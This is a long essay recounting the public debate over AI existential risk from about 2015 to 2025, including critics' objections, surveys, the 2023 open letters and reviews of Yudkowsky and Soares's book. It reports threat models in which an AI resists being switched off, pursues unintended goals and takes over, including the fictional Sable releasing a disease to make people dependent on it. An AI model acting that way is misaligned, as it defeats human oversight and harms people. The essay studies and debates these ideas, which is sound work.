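The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the idea of a machine that harms people while carrying out their instructions. He argued that a program clever enough to "subvert human society" to achieve a goal would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that it might well understand them, but if its makers had left those problems out of its goal, it would have no reason to treat them as problems. Brooks did not explain why a machine that understood what people want would also care about it.

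Like the psychologist Steven Pinker, LeCun relied on the projection objection. He held that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American the same autumn as Russell's article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that evolution gave animals a survival instinct, which led to an impulse to dominate others. AI has neither, they argued, because it did not evolve. Russell replied, as Bostrom had, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. But he went too far in concluding that machines will have such drives "anyway", a step Thorstad would later dispute.

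Russell also guessed at why his colleagues resisted such warnings. A large 2016 Stanford-based study of AI's future had described superhuman robots as probably impossible. Russell found this such an odd belief for AI researchers that he attributed it to "tribalism", a reflex to defend the field against outsiders. He may have been right, but he was speculating about motives, which he objected to when critics did it to Musk and Hawking.

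Others accused people who warned about AI of being against technology. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about AI, after a public vote. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a similar charge in July 2017, just after Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and needed regulating before something went wrong. Zuckerberg called such talk irresponsible and said that people arguing against AI were arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Musk tweeted that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Newspapers enjoyed the quarrel, though neither man had offered a new argument. Russell pointed out that nuclear engineers who plan for meltdowns are not against electricity, and that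 the Chernobyl accident did far more damage to nuclear power than any safety engineer had. In the two decades from 1991, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang responded to one of Musk's scenarios in an essay for BuzzFeed News in December 2017. Musk had imagined an AI system that was told to pick strawberries and covered the world in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that technology companies already pursue one goal without regard for anyone else. He thought Silicon Valley's leaders imagined superintelligence as a ruthless business because that was what they knew, and that they found it easier to worry about superintelligence than about regulating their own industry.

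Chiang's essay is a left-wing version of the projection objection, with capitalism in place of Pinker's male psychology. It also contains some of the distraction objection. Chiang did not make the industry-interest objection, because he accepted that the fear was probably sincere. The essay is persuasive about why the idea appealed to rich technologists, but it gives only a weak reason to think the idea false and may even support it. If companies full of ordinary people can do great harm by maximising a badly chosen number, it is not absurd to fear that a machine could.

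### Etzioni's survey

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle what the experts thought with a survey. In March 2016, the main American association of AI researchers, the AAAI, sent it anonymously for him to 193 of its fellows, a title reserved for people with long records in the field, and 80 replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records its only question, in which Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

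| Answer | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted 92.5% of the respondents as agreeing with him. According to the headline, experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

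The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts only when superintelligence would arrive, and had inferred from their answers whether they considered it a threat. The inference was wrong about Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey but did consider it a threat. They noted that the same figures would have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. The dates also did not contradict Bostrom, who had never claimed that a breakthrough was near.

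Dafoe and Russell pointed to a different survey, in which Bostrom had asked the hundred most cited AI researchers about risk. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is only somewhat better evidence about risk than Etzioni's survey, because just 29 of the hundred replied and an outcome can be bad on balance without being a catastrophe.

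In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He was also less dismissive than his headline. Inverse, a technology site, reported that he thought it reasonable to consider malevolent AI on a scale of fifty or a hundred years. It also reported that he cited the failure of AI systems at eighth-grade science tests as a sign of how far there was to go, though a program from his own institute passed one in September 2019.

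### "Human Compatible" and its critics

Russell's book "Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control" came out in October 2019. He argued that the field was working from a mistaken model, in which people write down an objective and a machine pursues it. Since nobody can write down everything people care about, a more capable machine will only be better at pursuing the wrong thing. He proposed machines that aim to satisfy human preferences, remain unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them from people's behavior. Such a machine would have a reason to let itself be switched off, because a person reaching for the switch is evidence that it has got something wrong.

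Most newspaper reviews of Russell's book were warm. Ian Sample of the Guardian called it "convincing" and the most important book on AI that year. Richard Waters of the Financial Times admired its "bracing intellectual rigour", and Matthew Hutson of the Wall Street Journal found it exciting. James McConnachie of the Times complained that the technical parts were too hard and the philosophical parts too easy, but still thought the book significant. The main critics were academics. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in Nature that Russell had not convinced him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive.

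The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was the other prominent critic. Her New York Times essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019) took up Russell's example of a climate control system that decides to restore the atmosphere by reducing the human population to zero. She argued that no such system could exist. In her view, human intelligence is a single integrated thing, and our emotions, biases and sense of self may be part of what makes it general. A machine with general intelligence would need something similar. Its goals would develop along with the rest of its mind, in human society, and she thought common sense would restrain it. The imagined superintelligence, with a computer's speed and precision but no common sense, combines abilities that may not go together. She cited the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suspected that a thinking computer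 might be no good at adding fast, just as we can't use the elaborate calculations our neurons perform to total a grocery bill.

Mitchell's rebuttal is better than most of the earlier ones because she argued against Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, whereas Brooks had mostly assumed the claim was false. She admitted that she could not prove her view. Language models have since provided some evidence for it, because they picked up a good deal of common sense from human writing without anyone inserting it. But a model that is poor at mental arithmetic can run a calculator program, which is evidence against her view. Her forecast that general AI would take "many decades, if not centuries" now looks much too long. She was closer to Russell than her essay suggests, since he too wanted to stop inserting fixed objectives into machines. They disagreed about whether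 good values would come with intelligence or would need deliberate design.

Scepticism of this kind was still not tied to a political party. *Doubting the AI Mystics* (2019), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, used Mitchell's book "Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans" to argue that AI would not enslave anyone soon. The author was impressed by AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours and then played a hundred games against one of the best existing programs without losing. But chess has clear rules and an obvious way to keep score, and Mitchell had argued that AI did well only under such conditions.

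It is unclear whether Russell's standing changed the tone of coverage. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued "Human Compatible" partly as an "artifact", proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. Of the two newspapers that allow a direct comparison, the Guardian went from calling it unwise to dismiss Bostrom to finding Russell convincing, while the Financial Times was favourable both times. The change at the Guardian is weak evidence that Russell's standing mattered, because different people wrote the reviews, Russell's book was funnier and easier to read, and AI had improved a great deal in five years. Some writers had also stopped presenting the dispute as one between celebrities and experts before the book appeared. Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (March 2019) presented it as a dispute among experts.

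Russell's standing probably made it harder to dismiss the worry as an outsider's mistake, though it didn't make Mitchell or Leslie any more inclined to agree with him. Mitchell mocked him and Bostrom as the "superintelligentsia", but she could hardly claim that Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, did not understand AI, and she argued about the nature of intelligence instead.

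## The open letters of spring 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late November 2022 and GPT-4, a more capable language model, in mid-March 2023. Reviewers of Bostrom's and Russell's books had been judging arguments about machines that did not exist, but now anyone with a web browser could talk to an AI system and form an opinion of it. Eleven weeks after GPT-4 came out, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk from AI alongside that of nuclear war.

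### From the pause letter to the Statement on AI Risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, but newspapers reported it on 29 March. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify. If they could not arrange this quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm done by AI. On 31 March, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw systems already on the market.

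The letter asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate all jobs, "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or take control of our civilisation. Only the last two fears belong to the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The letter's first footnote cites Bostrom and Carlsmith alongside "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Bender and Gebru rejected the letter and became two of its best-known critics.

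Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, among them Musk, Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI. The total later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio signed, although in 2015 he had worried about "the fear-mongering". Gary Marcus also signed, although in 2013 he had doubted that machines would ever want resources. Gates did not sign, because he didn't think asking one group to pause would solve anything.

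Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, did not sign the letter either, because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March TIME published his article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He argued that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first failure to control a superintelligence, so its makers would have to succeed on the first critical try. He thought the whole field would shut down the next day if AI developers had to meet even the standards for an ordinary bridge. He wanted governments to ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to enforce the ban by bombing data centres if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war.

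The article had some respectful readers. The conservative historian Niall Ferguson, in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, wrote that Yudkowsky was "not some random Cassandra". But the demand for airstrikes gave people who had never heard the argument an easy reason to dismiss it. Yudkowsky also called everyone's death "the obvious thing that would happen", a much stronger claim than any Bostrom or Russell had made.

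On 30 March a reporter, identified in Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling* as the Fox News correspondent, raised both texts at the White House press briefing. According to the White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Doocy first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted. Jean-Pierre said the letter's concerns overlapped with the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles on safety, civil rights and civil liberties from the previous October. Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy," he said. "But is it?" She replied that there was a comprehensive process in place and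 thanked him for the drama.

Some of the laughter was at Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre called "quite something". But she had no answer ready for the prediction, as she did for the letter, and the blueprint she kept citing was written to protect people from the AI that existed in 2022.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in early May to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and LeCun for work on the neural networks behind systems like ChatGPT. In 2015 TechCrunch had dismissed Wozniak as having no connection to AI, a criticism nobody could make of Hinton. A year after his resignation, The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024) described him as a public authority on the threat. His resignation had less effect on politicians. Fortune (2026) recalled that AI was still "mostly a story of astonishment" when he quit, and that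 extinction stayed largely absent from the floor of the US Senate.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May. Its single 22-word sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause, law or regulator. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree to it. An accompanying note said that experts still found it hard to speak up about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to make this easier.

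*The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (Morozov, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed the statement. They included Hinton, Bengio, over a hundred professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Gates signed this time. Bart Selman, who had described the 2015 letter as partly an attempt to calm the press, signed both 2023 texts. Martin Rees, who had once compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, signed the statement.

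As in 2015, signing did not reveal much about what a person feared most. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed in May 2023, but Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) described the public warnings about AI as a cover for "battles among deeply divided factions", some of them worried about far-future risks "that sound like science fiction". Still, everyone who signed in May had endorsed a text that used the word "extinction", while the 2015 letter had mentioned only "pitfalls".

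### The headlines

The New York Times covered both documents, but its headlines shifted in focus from a famous man's request to the danger itself. In March it reported that Musk and others had called for a pause, citing "profound risks to society". In May the headline was "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", with quotation marks to show that the phrase was not the newspaper's own. The Washington Post's headline also put "risk of extinction" in quotation marks, and added that the risk was "on par with nukes".

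The Independent's coverage changed in a similar way. On 1 April, its headline for Asher's (2023) report on the White House briefing, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, focused on the laughter. On 31 May, it ran an explainer on the warning of human extinction, billed as "all you need to know".

The Guardian put Musk's name in two headlines within three days of the pause letter's release, and the second was about the controversy over the letter. Wired's headline, *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, was wrong, because the letter had not asked for a pause on ChatGPT. The story described the long-term danger as a "distant prospect". The British tabloids had been making light of chatbots. One ran the headline "Attack of the psycho chatbot" and later put "Psycho killer chatbots are befuddled by Wordle" on its front page.

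Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quoted those two and treated them as funny. It complained that serious papers had adopted the same tone, and cited "If we don't master AI, it will master us", a New York Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had all signed the pause letter. So the argument appeared in the Times's opinion pages about two months before it appeared in its news headlines.

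The wording of the statement probably explains much of the change in May. The 2015 letter was so mild that headline writers had to add the sociopathic supercomputer themselves. Reporters covering the pause letter could focus on jobs, propaganda, Musk or loss of control. The statement was a single sentence, and its most striking word was "extinction". Even a cautious outlet could quote it without endorsing it. The editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists told Columbia Journalism Review that its short article had simply said that the statement existed and that people had different "takes" on the dangers.

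Officials also responded differently. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully" at it. When reporters asked Jean-Pierre about it, she said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Two months earlier, she had thanked Doocy for the drama when he asked about a man who wanted to bomb data centres. The two questions were not really comparable, because the statement came from several hundred professors and executives who had made no specific demands.

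### The distraction objection

Few people had objected before 2023 that warnings of an AI catastrophe distract from present harms, but within days of the pause letter this was the most common complaint. Gebru and others criticised the letter for amplifying a "futuristic, dystopian sci-fi scenario" when AI was already doing damage. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar argument in response to Hinton on 15 May, saying that experts had been warning about present risks for years. They also brought up the environment, estimating that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. They thought concentrating on "long-term imagined risks" did a disservice to people AI was already harming.

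Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made the case most concretely in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, which listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and criminal justice. These harms have identifiable victims, and regulators could act on them without settling any question about superintelligence.

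Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made a different argument, about urgency, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement. They wrote that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. The leaders were not doing so, and Lazar and his colleagues doubted that most of them believed it. The argument is awkward for the executives but less effective against Hinton or Russell, who could give the usual reply that work on the risk should start early.

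In June, the scientific journal Nature backed the objection in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes its conclusion, which contrasts "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with "serious discussion about actual risks". That contrast assumes that the risk of losing control of AI is not an actual one, which is the point Hinton and Nature's editors disagreed about.

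Price thought the editors had forgotten a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can ignore it. He illustrated the rule with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in a hundred. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggested a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he put at roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Price was not neutral, since he had signed the pause letter and co-founded a Cambridge centre for studying existential risk.

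Price's rule is a good reply to anyone who says the danger is too speculative to think about. A standard objection to such rules is that they let anyone demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price answered that the probabilities experts gave for AI were far from tiny. That is true of many of them, but they were educated guesses, whereas the Challenger engineers were judging a rocket they had built. The rule also doesn't specify how much attention is enough, so a regulator who accepted it completely could still think that facial recognition deserved most of this year's budget.

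Others denied that there was a choice to make. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, said on the day of the statement that societies could manage several risks at once. That August, Brauner and Chan argued in a TIME article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. This is plausible for some problems, such as systems that nobody can interpret, but it is hard to see how it applies to deepfake pornography. Swoboda and colleagues later examined the objection premise by premise and conceded that a warning could distract people if it was abstract, dealt only with AI that did not yet exist, and explicitly played down present harms. The pause letter did none of these things consistently, since two of its four questions were about propaganda and jobs.

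A House of Lords committee also took up the objection, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

### A test of the distraction objection

Most of this dispute went on without evidence about whether anybody had been distracted. The best evidence so far comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for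 ideology and gender.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep differences in style from affecting the answers, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

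If the distraction objection were right about readers, people who had just read about extinction should have cared less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of these immediate harms. The p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

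| What participants rated about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
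| Impact if they happened | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what the distraction objection predicts, though only one of the six is significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, just missed significance. It fits the objection, but it did not reappear in the third experiment. Reading about extinction did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

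The paper's title slightly overstates its results, which did not consistently show distraction but did not rule it out. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The participants also read five headlines once and answered straight away, so months of alarming coverage might affect people differently.

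The larger difficulty is that many of the critics were talking about institutions. A survey respondent can rate extinction and bias equally high, but an editor who leads with one story has to put the other somewhere else, and a grant or an hour of a minister's time can be used only once. *Nature* and Gebru could therefore be right about newsrooms or research budgets even if they were wrong about readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, accepting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Testing for an effect on institutions would require article counts and spending records from before and after the letters.

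### The industry-interest objection

The May statement invited a more serious accusation of self-interest than Dan Gordon's joke about jobs for philosophers, because the people warning about the product were selling it. Three days after the statement appeared, the Atlantic published an article by Matteo Wong headlined "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", which also circulated as *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023). It opens with the "merchants of artificial intelligence" warning once again about "the existential might of their products". Wong pointed out that executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had toured the capitals for several weeks before the statement, asking for limited regulation.

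Wong's article combines the two objections, since a decoy is a deliberate distraction. Undark offered a motive. Fixing present harms costs money, and investors had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off staff who worked on privacy, security and ethics. Public worry about a distant threat would be much easier for a company to deal with, and nobody could say what acting on the "risk of extinction" would involve. The vagueness of the statement lends this argument some support.

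Naomi Klein's Guardian essay from early May often appears alongside Wong's, but Klein, the left-wing author of "The Shock Doctrine", was attacking the industry's promises. Romero's *AI's Greatest Lie* (2023) recounts how she took "hallucination", the industry's term for a chatbot's inventions, and applied it to the executives. According to ArnoldIT's *AI Builders and the Illusions they Promote* (2023), she also argued that calling an error a hallucination makes a product sound like a mind and helps sustain the myth that AI will be humanity's salvation. She thought AI might help to end poverty or disease in a society organised around people's well-being, but she did not think we lived in one. The essay came out three weeks before the statement, so it can't be a reply to it. But critics could easily extend its reasoning to warnings of catastrophe, because a machine that might end the world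 sounds just as impressive as one that might save it. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* had already made that connection in its response to the pause letter.

Writers on the left and elsewhere were suspicious of the companies. The New Statesman (2023), a left-wing British weekly, said technology firms needed everyone to know they were racing to build "what may or may not be a doomsday device", and that Musk had started his own company after calling for a pause. UnHerd, which is hard to place politically but has many conservative writers, said entrepreneurs wanted to look trustworthy while governments were deciding how to regulate them. In the London business paper City A.M., Lesh, in *We shouldn’t take those predicting the AI doomsday too seriously*, compared the experts to the Terminator offering to save people who do as they are told, and worried about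 rules that would stifle innovation.

These writers agreed that the companies stood to gain, but disagreed about how. According to Price, Nature's editorial claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The Conversation claimed nearly the reverse, that the companies wanted regulation because it would shut out competitors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed that the government license firms to train powerful models, and Mostaque had called such licences "a kinda moat". Wong's phrase "limited regulation" partly reconciles the two claims, since a large company might welcome a licence it was sure to get and oppose a law about the data it had already used. But a theory that explains both support for regulation and opposition to it needs evidence from inside the companies, and none of these articles had any.

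The objection that the warnings were marketing fits the statement much better than the pause letter. Altman gave up nothing by signing the statement, and it made his product sound momentous. The pause letter asked companies to stop making their next product, so it made little sense as advertising, although a competitor who had fallen behind might have welcomed a pause. Neither motive explains why Hinton, who gave up a job at Google, or the hundred or so professors signed. The heads of the largest technology companies, including Meta and Nvidia, mostly played down the danger, although they had as much to sell as anyone.

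AlgorithmWatch restated the objection in 2026 in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, noting that even the nuclear industry never tried to promote itself by stressing how catastrophic its product might be, and always minimised the risk. It takes this as a sign of how new the AI companies' strategy is. But it could equally mean that frightening the public is bad for business, and that some of the executives who did so in 2023 meant what they said.

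## The reviews of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", 2025

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky put his case to general readers in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Two years earlier, he had asked governments to be ready to bomb data centres. Little, Brown published the book with the subtitle "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All" in America, while the British edition had the calmer "The Case Against Superintelligent AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it reached eighth place among Apple's nonfiction books and second in Britain, and that it soon appeared on the New York Times bestseller list.

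### Grown, not crafted

Bostrom had worried mainly that an AI system would do what its makers told it to do, and that they would find out too late that they had asked for the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares think the makers can't even get a system to do what they ask. Modern AI systems are neural networks, which consist of billions or trillions of numbers that an automatic process adjusts repeatedly until the system does well at its tasks. Engineers don't choose the numbers, and nobody can tell from them what goals the system will pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They compare AI engineers to biologists, who can link certain genes to certain diseases but, as UnHerd's reviewer put it, can't look at an embryo's DNA and tell that the child will like maths and play the guitar.

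*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expects training to produce AI systems with goals, because training rewards success and systems that pursue goals succeed more often. But many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having children, and humans later invented contraception. The book argues that a superintelligent system would probably end up with aims that nobody chose and that had nothing to do with keeping people alive, and that it would want the resources people live on. People would lose to it as chess players lose to the program Stockfish, and predicting exactly how would require being as good as the machine. The book also argues, as Yudkowsky had in 2023, that the system's makers would get no second attempt.

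Yudkowsky and Soares are also far more certain than Bostrom. Kevin Roose's 2025 profile of Yudkowsky in the New York Times opens with their first meeting, when Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing Roose at 99.5%. In The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, Soares told Paul Wood that a child born now was more likely to die by AI than to finish high school. That puts the likely date within about eighteen years, whereas Bostrom had refused to give one. This pessimism predates the book. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that on April Fool's Day in 2022 a co-founder of MIRI announced "death with dignity" as its new strategy, because humanity was not going to solve alignment.

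Bostrom called for research, but Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop AI development. Under their plan, nobody could own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and governments would enforce the ban with airstrikes if sabotage and diplomacy failed. To reach ordinary readers, they open each chapter with a parable and spend three chapters on a story about an AI system called Sable. Sable releases a virus that seems mild but later causes cancers, so that people turn to the AI for cures. Many reviewers who disliked the book disliked the parables and the Sable story most.

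### The British reviews

The right-leaning Times and the left-leaning Guardian both recommended the book. Tom Whipple, the science editor of the Times, thought the authors' claims were both dire and credible, and found that parts of the book read like a thriller. He hoped the authors were wrong, because he could see no way to avoid the ending they predicted. David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, found the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" but, unlike Whipple, thought there was still time to avert a disaster. That December, Anjana Ahuja chose it as one of the Guardian's best science books of the year and called it "chillingly plausible".

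UnHerd's reviewer gave the fullest defence of the argument, answering the no-mind objection much as Häggström had answered Searle. The reviewer argued that a chess program guards its king and attacks yours, whether or not anyone calls that "wanting". The reviewer also thought the idea that software in a box can't hurt anyone was already hard to believe fifteen years earlier, and had become silly now that companies had connected AI to the internet, factories and weapons.

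The reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares were overconfident but said this made little difference. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, called himself a "boring moderate" for putting the chance that AI kills everyone below 25%. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose thought AI "easy to control". Pope rejected the comparison with evolution, arguing that training is more like how a person learns and so is unlikely to produce strange and dangerous values. Even so, he and Belrose put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at roughly 1%. The reviewer asked who would play Russian roulette with a hundred-chambered revolver, and wished the head of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would write a chapter-by-chapter rebuttal explaining why the risk was worth taking.

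This is a good defence because it doesn't depend on the authors' certainty, and it puts the burden on the people building the systems. But the estimates come from people who had studied the argument for years and taken it seriously enough to give a number. The roboticist Rodney Brooks would presumably have given a much lower one. The chess program doesn't settle the matter either, because its goal is limited to the game, and a system would need goals beyond its immediate task to resist being switched off.

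Two British papers published mixed reviews. Ian Leslie of the left-leaning Observer found it "a lot of fun" for a book about extinction, and thought the authors told their story with "barely suppressed glee". He doubted that superintelligence was imminent, or that it would probably wipe out humanity if it came. In the Times Literary Supplement, the American psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, called the book thoughtful and entertaining but "deeply flawed". He thought the situation was worrying, but not nearly as much as the authors suggested. In a post about his review, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, Marcus summarized his view as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

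Jacob Aron of New Scientist found the argument compelling on the surface but "fatally flawed". He disputed what it means for a machine to want something, and compared the case to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. He also wrote that billions of people faced climate change, which the book hardly mentioned. The comparison to Pascal's wager works against people who ask the public to act on a tiny probability, as Wood did in the Spectator when he called for caution if there was "even the slimmest chance" of destroying all life. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the probability is close to one, so Aron needed to show that it was low. Mowshowitz complained in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, a friendly roundup of reviews, that Aron never explained the flaw except by arguing over the word "wanting".

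The Spectator, a conservative weekly, ran Wood's favourable review in its American edition and, three weeks later, an unfavourable one by Ball in its British edition. In *The end is nigh*, Ball (2025) compared the book's parables to "a school play about road safety" and noticed that in story after story the sceptics scoff at the wise alarmist and then die horribly. His best objection was that the proposed treaty would require the nuclear powers to trust one another while bombing third countries, and China to stand by if the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. He was less fair in complaining that the book skips over why safeguards would fail and why we would die, because it gives whole chapters to both questions, though he could reasonably have called those chapters unconvincing. He also mentioned that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction had inspired the leader of a violent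 cult and a colleague of the cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried, but that has no bearing on whether Yudkowsky is right about AI.

Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, went furthest in this direction. Writing for the left-wing New Statesman, he called Yudkowsky's rationalist movement "an often racist cult", said Yudkowsky was not a serious person, and traced his ideas to a fear of death made worse by the loss of his nineteen-year-old brother in 2004. The passage on the brother is sympathetic, and the theory may even be true. But Watkins admitted that he couldn't say whether AI would one day kill us all, so his review assesses Yudkowsky and his admirers rather than the book's argument. It is also misleading about the book. Watkins thought Yudkowsky's opinions had been toned down for the airport shops, with "no talk of nuclear strikes on data centres this time", but the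 book still calls for airstrikes, as the 2023 article did.

### The American reviews

The three best-known left-leaning American outlets to review the book all disliked it. Stephen Marche reviewed it in the New York Times in August, before its publication, alongside "The AI Con" by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who had argued in 2023 that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. Marche compared Yudkowsky and Soares's book to a Scientology manual and said reading it was like being stuck in a room with college students on their first mushroom trip. He also complained that it "fails to define the terms of its discussion", including "superintelligence" and "intelligence".

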